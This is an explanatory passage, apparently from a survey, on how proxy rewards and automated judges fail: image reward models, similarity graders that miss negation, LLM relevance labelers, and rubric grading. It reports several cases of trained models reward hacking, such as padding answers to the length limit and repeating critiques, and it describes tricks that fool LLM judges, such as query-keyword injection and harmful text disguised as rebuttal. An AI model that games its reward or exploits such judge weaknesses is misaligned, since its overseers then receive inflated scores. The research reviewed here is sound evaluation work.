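Training on HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic, and they matched their prompts slightly less well than before training, which is reward hacking by almost any definition. ORM improved all three scores even though it doesn't detect bent rackets. With the smaller Janus-Pro model, which started from much lower scores, every reward, including HPS, improved all three. So a reward that misses artifacts completely can still improve a weak generator overall, at least in GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o may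 miss some of the same faults, so its judgment shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

### How far human choices go

Training on human choices removed most of CLIP's penalty for detail, and it rewards a generator for making pictures attractive, which an object detector doesn't. But HPS was trained on hundreds of thousands of choices and still failed to distinguish sound pictures from distorted ones. HPSv3, a newer model of the same kind, has similar trouble. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a picture optimized for it got a high score while missing details of the prompt. ImageReward held up better when Black and colleagues trained a generator on it with four prompts. A separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures for only one prompt, "four wolves in the park", so counting was again the weak spot.

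Updating the reward during training also helps, but doesn't remove the bias. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) updated its reward adversarially and still found that optimizing for PickScore tended to lower image quality.

Combining rewards helped more than Hong and colleagues' phrase "only partially mitigates" suggests. On the larger model, HPS and the detector together beat either one alone on all three of GPT-4o's scores, probably because each penalized what the other encouraged. Garish colors can't raise a picture's combined score much if the detector no longer finds the cow. Combining the rewards doesn't help with flaws that neither one penalizes, such as distorted objects.

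Limiting drift from the original generator restrains good and bad changes alike. The usual method is the same penalty as in the drawer experiments, with strength $\beta$. Suppose 1 picture in 200 repeats the prompt in writing, and such pictures score $2\beta$ higher than an average one. Ideal training then makes them $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as common relative to average pictures, so about 1 in 28 will have writing. Doubling the penalty reduces the factor to $e$, or about 2.7, and the share to about 1 in 74. Writing still becomes more common, though less so, and the stronger penalty holds back real improvements in the same way. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, likewise conclude that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward. Black and colleagues used no penalty and instead stopped each run before the pictures deteriorated, judging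 this by eye. They cite evidence that the penalty may have much the same effect as stopping early.

An artifact detector supplies information that the other rewards lack. Adding it raised realism in every run, and the largest drawback was losing some of the aesthetic score that came from exaggerated color. However, it checks only for the failures its designers thought to include. Written text isn't among the failures that Hong and colleagues describe, so a neatly lettered, well-lit sign would probably pass. A developer could fill this gap with an OCR program that takes away reward whenever it detects words that nobody requested. The developer would first have to decide which prompts should produce text, and as the slogans show, that isn't always obvious from the prompt.

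## Text similarity as a judge of answers

It is harder for a program to judge a long written answer than to check a picture for stray lettering, so developers often compare the answer with a reference, an answer to the same question that somebody has already written. The reference replaces the target description, and the fit score measures how closely the new answer matches it. However, a wrong answer can share nearly all of the reference's words, and a right answer can share almost none.

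### One word out of seven

BERTScore, which the turtle experiment used, compares two texts token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). A language model gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between token $i$ of an answer with $m$ tokens and token $j$ of a reference with $n$ tokens. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which used BERTScore on text about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires, gives the formulas:

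$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is high if everything in the answer has a close match in the reference. Recall, $R$, is high if everything in the reference has a close match in the answer. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, found no setting that was clearly best but suggested $F$ for judging translations.

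Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and a model answers "the drug is not safe in pregnancy". Identical words have a similarity of about 1, and the best match for "not" might be 0.5. Recall is then 1, precision is 6.5/7 = 0.93, and $F$ is 0.96. In practice, "safe" gets a slightly different embedding after "not", which lowers the score a little. Another model answers "pregnant women can take this medicine without risk", which agrees with the reference but shares no words with it. If its best matches average 0.7 in both directions, $F$ is 0.70, so the dangerous answer scores much higher than the one that agrees with the reference.

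The extra word lowers precision even less in a longer text. If an answer copies a 100-token reference and adds one "not", its precision is 100.5/101, or 0.995.

The other common method gives each text a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity of the two. SemScore, which *A-VERT* (2025) describes as a metric for instruction-following models, works this way. One word could in principle change the whole embedding a lot, but training may discourage that. Both sentences about the drug respond to the question "is the drug safe in pregnancy?", so a model that learns to match questions with relevant passages has to place both near the question, and therefore fairly near each other.

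### Reversals that beat paraphrases

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the grader counts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the reference answer is at least 0.8. Across nine encoder configurations, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

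Frias also audited a program meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changes an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 rewrites that did so, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 for similarity. Frias describes this kind of check as firing backwards, but this one never fired, because it required a score below 0.60 and even the least similar rewrite scored 0.83. A higher threshold would have helped little, because rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity usually scored higher than faithful ones.

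Much of this is due to shared words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. Most encoders scored every reversal as more similar to the original than every full restatement. When shared wording was held equal, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So reversing the meaning does change these encoders' embeddings, but changing the wording changes them more. The figures are rough because each comparison used only about ten pairs of each type, all from one model and labeled by one person.

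In an earlier test on ordinary news-style sentences, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original sentence, and the ninth scored the two equally. This example was worse than average. The paraphrase was closer 77% of the time for pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, but the negation was closer about half the time for pairs rated as only roughly equivalent.

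Cao points out that the human ratings in such collections mostly reflect topic. Raters using the usual scale aren't told to give a denial a low score, so an encoder that treats a sentence and its negation as roughly equivalent is partly matching the ratings its developers measured it against.

Cosine similarity does much better when the paraphrase keeps most of the original's words. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) collected pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact, usually a number. It translated each sentence into German and back to get a paraphrase, and kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalized word. Plain cosine ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of the paraphrases. An answer judge should behave this way, but the result depends on the right answer being worded much like the reference.

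Search engines face a related problem. NevIR, a 2023 test, has pairs of passages that are nearly identical except for a negation, with one question for each passage. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the passages correctly for both questions, so guessing would earn 25%. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search system that took 70% of its score from a recent embedding model and the rest from word matching. The system was right on 52.3% of single questions but only 10.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it preferred the same passage for both questions in about 83% of the pairs.

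Texts that argue opposite sides also tend to score as similar. In ArguAna, where the task is to find the counterargument to a given argument, Banerjee and Usbeck report that plain cosine similarity scored 0.657 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A search that always ranked the single right answer second would score 0.63. So a search for texts similar to an argument tends to rank its rebuttal near the top. A judge that scored essays by their similarity to a reference essay could therefore give high marks to one that argued the opposite side.

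### Repairs for negation

Letting a model read both texts together works better than comparing their separate embeddings. In the experiment by Bian and colleagues, a language model with 14 billion parameters graded each question and passage together. With the old score used to break ties, this raised accuracy to 77.5% on single questions and 59.0% on pairs. The labels limit how high any system can score. When people reviewed 76 of the questions, they saw no difference between the passages for 19 and disagreed with the official answer for at least five more.

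Cao leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each number in the embedding counts. For a set of sentences with their paraphrases and negations, one can work out how much each dimension $k$ adds to the gap between the paraphrase's cosine and the negation's. If $\bar v_k$ is the average contribution, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}.$$

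With $a = 2$, a dimension with $\bar v_k = 1$ gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of one with $\bar v_k = 0$. Cao uses these weights only for tasks where negation matters, because tasks such as sorting documents by topic need the original weighting. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the encoder on examples of negation and hedging that a language model has written.

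Repairs like these can look better than they are. Frias tried a gate that took word overlap into account, and its balanced accuracy was 75% on one set of rewritten instructions but only 53% on another set written in a separate session. Banerjee and Usbeck trained a model to detect contradictions, then replaced what it had learned about each query with an average over all queries, so that the learned part of the score depended only on the passage. On three standard benchmarks, the model still kept 79% to 95% of its gain over plain cosine. It had mostly learned the general features of contradicting passages, regardless of the query, much as one repaired version of CLIP treated all negated captions alike.

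### Right answers in other words

Few wrong answers differ from the answer key by only one word. A student who names the wrong disease will usually use different words from the key, so the similarity score works well on average. In *From Small to Large* (2026), medical answers that a language model judged correct had an average similarity of 0.695 to the key, and those it judged incorrect averaged 0.284. These averages don't show how many answers a similarity threshold would misclassify.

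The answer key may also be much shorter than a good answer. *SMILE* (2025) gives an example in which the reference is "yes" and the model gives a long response, most of which has nothing in the reference to match. *SMILE* uses a small language model to rewrite the reference once as a full answer in the style of the responses. The score then combines similarity to this new text with a check for the original keywords.

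Rewriting can't help when a problem has several good solutions. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) studied 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. They transcribed the handwriting in five ways, from literal text to a description of the student's method, and embedded every version with nine methods. If the embeddings captured quality, pairs of similar solutions should have received similar scores from the human graders. The relationship was consistent but modest. They point out that two solutions can look alike but differ in one crucial sign, and that solutions using different valid methods can both earn full marks.

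A text-similarity score can be poor even as a measure of similarity. For *SEFORA* (2026), people rated pieces of feedback on student essays only for how similar they were. BERTScore and two small encoders had correlations below 0.3 with these ratings. OpenAI's larger embedding model reached 0.67, but only when each text began with a phrase identifying it as an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph. The researchers still found the best automatic score too inaccurate to rely on.

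### Training toward the reference

Similarity is attractive as a training reward because a small encoder can score thousands of answers with little compute. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared it with rewards trained on judgments of quality. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the group. The prompts ranged from requests for simple explanations to general writing tasks.

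The researchers' own reward, PrefBERT, also takes the reference as input along with the answer. It predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which it rescales to between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. The other rewards were BERTScore, ROUGE-L (which looks for words that appear in the same order in both texts) and GRM, a preference model that doesn't use a reference. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated a smaller sample without knowing which model wrote each one.

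| Reward | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B model | GPT-4's rating, 3B model | People's rating, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated both models worse after training on BERTScore, and the smaller one much worse. Human raters saw almost no change in the larger one. Training on raw similarity therefore did little or no good, while training on PrefBERT helped on every measure. The overall human rating reported for PrefBERT, 3.36, must be wrong because its averages on the three sets of prompts are all at least 3.5, so its real lead may be larger. Some of PrefBERT's advantage could come from layout, since 81% of answers after PrefBERT training used headings, lists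 or similar formatting, compared with 24% after BERTScore training.

The preference model's reward instead rose with length, and the generator soon wrote as much as the limit allowed. GPT-4 rated these answers above those of every other trained model, but people disliked them. A language model used as a judge won't detect this kind of reward hacking if it shares the reward's bias.

Li and colleagues suspect that BERTScore's signal was too weak, because its scores changed little during training. But the problem may have been noise, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.851, 0.852, 0.853 and 0.854, their normalized scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Trivial differences in wording can therefore have as much influence as large differences in quality.

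The references were probably also part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained other copies of the models to imitate the references directly, and GPT-4's rating of the 3B model fell from 3.59 to 2.59. Many of the references were casual Reddit posts or the output of an older language model. If a model already writes better than its references, its answers get worse as they become more like the references, even if the encoder measures similarity perfectly.

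### When closeness to a tutor helped

Better references may explain why a similar reward worked for Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and explain its reasoning. Tutors had written an explanation for each question. The similarity part of the reward was

$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(v, v_{\text{tutor}}) - \cos(v, \bar v)\big],$$

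where $v$ is the embedding of the model's explanation and $\bar v$ is an average embedding of texts from the dataset. All the explanations resemble each other to some extent, and the subtraction removes the credit for that. It also penalizes generic explanations, which lie close to the average. Generic answers were one of the faults Li and colleagues noticed in their BERTScore model, whose reward had no such term.

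Three language models compared the explanations, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on similarity scored 1554, the one trained on ROUGE 1507, the one trained with a language model as judge 1481, and the baseline 1467. An 87-point lead over the baseline means winning about 62% of comparisons against it. These gains are worthwhile, but no people compared the explanations, and the result for the language-model judge comes from a single setup.

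The model earned a separate point for choosing the right option, so the similarity score didn't have to detect wrong answers. In practice the similarity score stayed between 0 and 1, so an explanation that closely followed the tutor's but ended in the wrong option could hardly outscore one that ended in the right option. Accuracy was about 58% with all three rewards, which suggests that similarity improved the explanations but not the answers. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) is stricter about putting correctness first. Its program computes an answer's similarity to an expert solution only if the answer is correct. It compares gradients (the changes each answer would make to the model) instead of texts, but a text reward could use the same rule.

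Pappone and colleagues warn that a model could still game their reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows how this can happen. It describes training a judge that writes critiques, with a reward for critiques similar to human-written ones. At first the reward measured recall, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. In BERTScore's formula for recall, for example, adding text gives every part of the reference another chance at a good match and carries no penalty.

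The researchers then used $F$, which includes precision. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its similarity reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. Precision doesn't penalize repetition in BERTScore either. If an answer appears twice, every copied token still has a match, so $P$ and $R$ stay the same apart from small effects of context. To address the repeated critiques, the researchers instructed the scorer to check first for repeated arguments.

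### Similarity to what people preferred

In all these cases, somebody chose a reference and hoped it represented quality. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) instead builds its reference from behavior that people preferred. Its method, SARA, scores simulated robots by their cosine similarity to that reference, but learns from the same kind of data as an ordinary preference model.

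SARA starts with 100 to 500 pairs of attempts at a task, each labeled with the better attempt. It puts all the preferred attempts in one set and the rest in another. In each round of training, it randomly divides each set into two groups, and an encoder turns each group into a single embedding. A contrastive loss pulls the two preferred groups together, does the same for the two non-preferred groups, and pushes preferred and non-preferred groups apart. Because the groups change every round, the encoder has to find what the preferred attempts have in common.

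After training, the encoder turns the whole preferred set into one fixed embedding, $z^*$. If $z_t$ is the embedding of a new attempt up to time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*).$$

This is the usual fit score with an anchor that represents approval. The mismatched examples in training are attempts at the same task that people liked less, so the embedding directions that matter are those that separate better attempts from worse ones.

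To test the method, the researchers flipped some of the labels. They compared it with Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and a version of Preference Transformer that ignores the pairs it fits worst. These scores are averages over six tasks, and higher is better.

| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
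| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

With clean labels, the methods were about equal, and an agent trained on the true reward averaged 76.2. SARA's advantage appeared once a fifth of the labels were wrong, which is realistic given how often human labelers disagree. A wrong label directly pushes a Bradley-Terry model the wrong way, whereas in SARA the mislabeled attempt is one member of a large set and has little in common with the others. Removing the grouping and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to individual embeddings lowered the score on one hopping task from 84 to 65 with 10% of labels wrong.

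SARA's results varied a lot between runs, and on another hopping task with clean labels, it scored 80 while Preference Transformer scored 90. Rajaram and colleagues don't recommend SARA as a replacement when labels are good. The agents learned from recorded attempts and could not try new behavior, so they had few opportunities to hack the reward. The researchers did not test SARA on written answers.

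### What a reference has to be

Closeness to a reference ranks answers by quality only if every better answer is closer to the reference than every worse one. The reference must therefore be at least as good as the best answers it will be used to judge. The tutors' explanations may have been that good, but many of the Reddit posts were not. If the reference says something is safe, the encoder must also place an answer that says "not safe" farther from it than one that says "safe" in entirely different words. SARA's encoder can learn such distinctions from the attempts people rejected, which a general-purpose text encoder is not trained on.

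If there are several good ways to answer, one reference isn't enough, and averaging the embeddings of several can rank a muddled answer above valid ones. Suppose two valid solutions have embeddings at right angles. Their average points halfway between them, so each solution has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, while a muddled mixture of the two could score 1. Scoring an answer by its highest similarity to any single reference gives each valid solution 1 and the mixture 0.71. Rajaram and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a related extension that uses separate sets for behavior that people prefer for different reasons, such as fast and slow versions of a task.

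## Language models that label documents as relevant

People who evaluate search engines want to measure relevance itself, whereas in most of the earlier cases it stood in for some other goal. They need to know which passages answer a query, and they increasingly use large language models to label them. The labels are good enough to compare search systems, but a model sometimes labels a passage relevant only because it shares words with the query, and people sometimes take "relevant" to mean "correct".

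### From a query to a grade

The best-known academic tests of search systems belong to TREC, a conference series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Systems return passages for a set of queries, and assessors grade each passage. According to *UMBRELA* (2024), TREC's assessors are people such as retired intelligence analysts. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, give the scale in recent use:

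- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but contains no part of an answer.
- 2: it contains an answer, which may be unclear or hidden among other material.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains an answer.

When researchers need a yes or no, they count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

The UMBRELA program gives the same job to a language model. It is an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft's Bing has used since late 2022. The model receives the query, the passage and the scale, with instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to give one grade.

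The scale itself doesn't require the answer to be true. A passage that confidently gives the wrong dose of a drug fits the description of a 3. The step about trust may lower its grade, but a reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether it did.

### Passages that repeat the query

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, with three prompts each, on 4,222 passages that search systems had returned for 129 TREC queries. Most of the larger models agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies.

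The remaining errors were mostly irrelevant passages that GPT-4 labeled relevant. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 matched the assessors on 92% of the passages it called irrelevant but only 56% of those it called relevant. It accepted 53% of all passages, compared with 33% for the assessors. These figures imply that it accepted about 90% of the relevant passages and about 35% of the irrelevant ones.

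Words shared with the query seemed to be part of the reason. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it rightly accepted and 69% for those it rightly rejected.

Alaofi and colleagues gave the models passages that contained the query but no answer. Some were random words, and others were real passages that both the assessor and the model had previously labeled irrelevant. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 labeled about 26% of the nonsense passages perfectly relevant. The two longer prompts lowered that rate, and the newer GPT-4o mostly avoided this error with all three prompts.

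The models made more errors on real passages, but GPT-4 mostly gave these passages a 1. Alaofi and colleagues count any grade above 0 as an error, which is a little harsh, because a passage that contains the query arguably does "seem related" and a grade of 1 still counts as irrelevant in a yes-or-no test.

Agreement with the assessors only partly predicted the size of these errors. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two was −0.68, which accounts for less than half of the variation. With the shortest prompt, the models agreed reasonably well with the assessors but were much easier to fool.

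### Whether newer models still do it

Strong models now seem to mostly avoid the crudest version of this error. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested a later version of GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o gave a grade of 2 or 3 to at most 1% of unrelated passages that contained the query or its keywords, and Llama did so for at most 2.9%.

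The same models were much more lenient with a relevant passage that also contained an unrelated sentence. GPT-4o gave 53% of these passages a 3 and 98% at least a 2. Under the scale's wording, a 2 is correct because the passage still contains the answer among other material, and a 3 is too high. The models also generally did not lower the grade when the extra sentence was potentially hateful. This is defensible if the grade measures only relevance, but anyone who used it as a sign of approval would be endorsing that sentence too.

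Some small open models still overrate passages that contain the query. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 rated most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant when they contained the query, while Mistral and Qwen3 were fairly robust.

They also tested matching words separately from matching meaning. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence said that these orange fish keep getting bigger, without using "goldfish" or "grow". Another listed the two words as an example of words grouped together, without giving any information about fish. Gemma graded passages with either kind of sentence about equally, while Qwen3 mostly kept passages with the second kind at 0.

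The models usually gave a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3, to otherwise irrelevant passages that contained one useful sentence. Yu and colleagues describe this as failing to recognize relevance. But a 2 is meant for such passages, so only the 1s were too low.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that adding the English query to passages raised the false positive rates of two larger open models, from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Translations of the query into seven other languages raised the rates by 3 to 10 points, so a passage can be wrongly labeled relevant without sharing the query's exact words.

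So the effect has shrunk unevenly, and the studies differ too much in design to say by how much. None of these three tested the largest commercial models of 2026.

At least one much newer model still shows a more general leniency. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that people gave an average grade of 0.79, while GPT-5.1 gave 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. The paper argues that part of the difference is real relevance that the human annotators missed.

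Upadhyay and colleagues' examples offer some support for this. One passage described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him. The model recognized him and gave the passage a 3 for a query about Marius, while the assessor gave it a 0. But the model also gave a 3 to advice on recycling batteries and light bulbs when the query was about electronic devices. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that unwarranted inferences by the model were more common than missed ones.

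### Using words and mentioning them

The sentence that lists "goldfish" and "grow" mentions the words without using them to make a statement about goldfish. Philosophers have discussed this distinction for nearly a century. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. People can mention whole claims too, for example by quoting one to say it is false.

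A content filter that misses this difference will flag people for rebutting the claims it is supposed to catch. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on pairs of posts in which one made a hateful or false statement and the other replied to it. One post, for example, called a COVID vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeated the phrase and explained why it was wrong. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

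The clearest failure came from a dedicated fake-news classifier, which flagged 95% of the false posts and 98% of the replies correcting them. It had apparently learned to detect a post's subject but not which side the post was on. GPT-4 did far better, flagging 92% of the false posts and 10% of the corrections. On hate speech, it flagged 80% of the hateful posts and 9% of the replies.

This is the same confusion of topic with stance that made text encoders score reversed instructions as close matches. The wording of the replies that GPT-4 mislabeled also suggests this confusion. GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag replies containing "vaccine", "gene" or "mRNA", and less likely to wrongly flag those containing blunt words of disagreement such as "fake" or "lies", so polite corrections were at greater risk than angry ones.

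In a separate task, the models only had to say whether a post used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the corrections as uses. It flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. Some replies may be harder to understand, which could explain both mistakes, but the next experiment makes a causal link between them more likely.

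Gligorić and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's prompt. In the new version, they defined the distinction, stated that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step.

| Posts flagged by GPT-4 | Original prompt | Prompt that teaches the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate speech | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Hateful posts | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Corrections of misinformation | 10.2% | 4.2% |
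| Posts with misinformation | 92.0% | 89.6% |

Wrongly flagged replies fell by 83% and wrongly flagged corrections by 59%. If the new prompt had only made GPT-4 more reluctant to flag anything, detection of the harmful posts should have fallen much more than it did. But Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could get harmful content past such a filter by disguising it as a rebuttal. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so current models may need less help.

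### Five principles and a set of pairs

A developer who wants a preference model can treat relevance as one of several criteria. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this for long answers in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They chose five principles and built pairs of answers in which one should be better on a particular principle. They call the rules for building these pairs axioms.

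| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Answer with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Answer to the same question with fewer upvotes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question |
| Grounding | ChatGPT's answer with relevant passages to cite | ChatGPT's answer without them, or based on irrelevant passages |
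| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer, with or without passages | Copy of an answer with believable errors added |
| Thoroughness | Combination of the two most upvoted answers, written by a language model | Answer with fewer upvotes than either |

The relevance pairs took the most care. For each question, the researchers found about ten related ones and excluded duplicates, whose answers would have been wrongly labeled as mismatches. They then drew rejected answers from the remaining questions in proportion to their upvotes. Many rejected answers were therefore popular and well written, so the model had to compare the answer with the question rather than rely on good style.

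The model reads the question and answer together and produces one score, $f$. For a preferred answer $x^+$ and a rejected answer $x^-$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\big).$$

The loss is zero once the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's by at least $\lambda$. For upvoted answers, $\lambda$ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so an answer with 100 votes should score at least 1 point higher than an answer with 10 votes, and at least about 0.3 points higher than an answer with 50. For most pairs written by a language model, which have no votes, $\lambda$ is 0.25.

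### What the relevance pairs added

Rosset and colleagues started with the upvote pairs and added the others in stages, testing each version in three ways. In the first test, the model ranked the answers to a Stack Exchange question together with about 40 answers to related questions. It scored 100 if it ranked the most upvoted answer first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on. The second test used people's choices between two answers from WebGPT, a model that searches the web. For the third, at least three people compared various language models' answers to difficult research questions.

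| Training pairs | Finding the top answer | Agreement on WebGPT answers | Agreement on research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 31.2 | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Plus relevance | 64.3 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Plus answers with and without passages | 65.5 | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Plus truthfulness and irrelevant passages | 65.8 | 58.6% | 65.9% |
| Plus thoroughness | 64.6 | 58.1% | 66.8% |

Relevance pairs doubled the score on the first test, where most of the wrong answers belonged to other questions. They helped slightly on the WebGPT answers, but always choosing the longer answer would have done better (56.7%). On the research questions, they lowered agreement with people by four points, to well below the 50% expected from guessing.

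An answer to a different question can hardly be good, so the first result matters for a search system or a forum. But once all the candidates address the question, relevance no longer distinguishes them. Comparing four stories written for the same premise gave a similar result.

This doesn't explain why agreement was worse than chance. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, and the model trained on upvotes and relevance agreed with them on only 16% of those pairs. Rosset and colleagues blame noisy upvotes and differences in style between people's answers and those of language models. Their explanation is plausible because the largest improvement came with the first pairs written by a language model. Some of that gain may come from exposure to such writing rather than from the principle of grounding.

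No version was trained on relevance pairs alone, so the experiment shows only what those pairs add to training on upvotes. The final model, with about 220 million parameters, judged the research questions slightly better than GPT-4 (66.8% against 65.4%). But GPT-4 also called 8.9% of the pairs ties, so the lead is weak evidence that the model is a better judge.

### On topic and wrong

Relevance is also a poor guide to which model gives correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored 15 models' answers to 737 legal questions on how directly each answer addressed the question, regardless of whether it was right, and on how well its facts matched an expert's answer.

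Average relevance and average correctness had a correlation of about −0.4 across the models, but 15 models are too few to show that the relationship is really negative. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest average relevance (0.824) but below-average correctness (0.340), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower relevance (0.758) and much higher correctness (0.447). A client who picked a legal assistant by relevance would have ranked Amazon's Nova Lite second, although it had the lowest correctness score. Using correctness as the benchmark's main measure of the written answers avoids this mistake.

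### Where the labels are enough

Good evidence supports using a language model's relevance labels for their original purpose, which is to rank search systems. At TREC in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 77 sets of search results from 19 teams twice, once with grades from NIST's assessors and once with grades from GPT-4o, on the same 27 queries. Based on the top 20 results, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, so about 95% of all pairs of systems came out in the same order.

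The agreement was this high even though GPT-4o was more lenient. It gave a 0 to about a third of the passages, while the assessors gave a 0 to about half. Leniency does little harm if it benefits every system equally. Let $p$ be the share of a system's results that are really relevant. If the grader accepts a share $t$ of relevant passages and a share $f$ of irrelevant ones, the measured share is

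$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p,$$

which rises with $p$ as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. With the rates implied for GPT-4 earlier, 0.90 and 0.35, a system with 50% relevant results measures 62.5% and one with 60% measures 68%. Both figures are too high, but the better system still wins.

The order can reverse if the grader's errors favor one system. Suppose the weaker system often returns passages that repeat the query without answering it, and the grader accepts 55% of its irrelevant results. Its measured score is then 72.5%, which ranks it above the stronger system. A similar bias can arise when a search system uses the same language model as the grader, because the two may make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite this circularity as a reason for caution.

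The labels are also less dependable for a single query. When systems were judged by their top 20 results, the average tau per query was 0.55, so roughly 22% of pairs of systems came out in a different order. Averaging over many queries removes much of this noise, and Upadhyay and colleagues found reasonable agreement with about ten. A search company can easily test that many, but a person who asks one question doesn't benefit from the averaging.

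## Language models that grade against a rubric

A rubric is a list of questions about an answer, each worth a set number of points, whereas a relevance label records a single judgment about a passage. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well chatbots handle conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it.

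For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that describe something an answer might do, and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. An LLM grader, meaning a large language model that scores outputs, decides whether the chatbot's answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points for the criteria the answer met and divides by the most it could have earned:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

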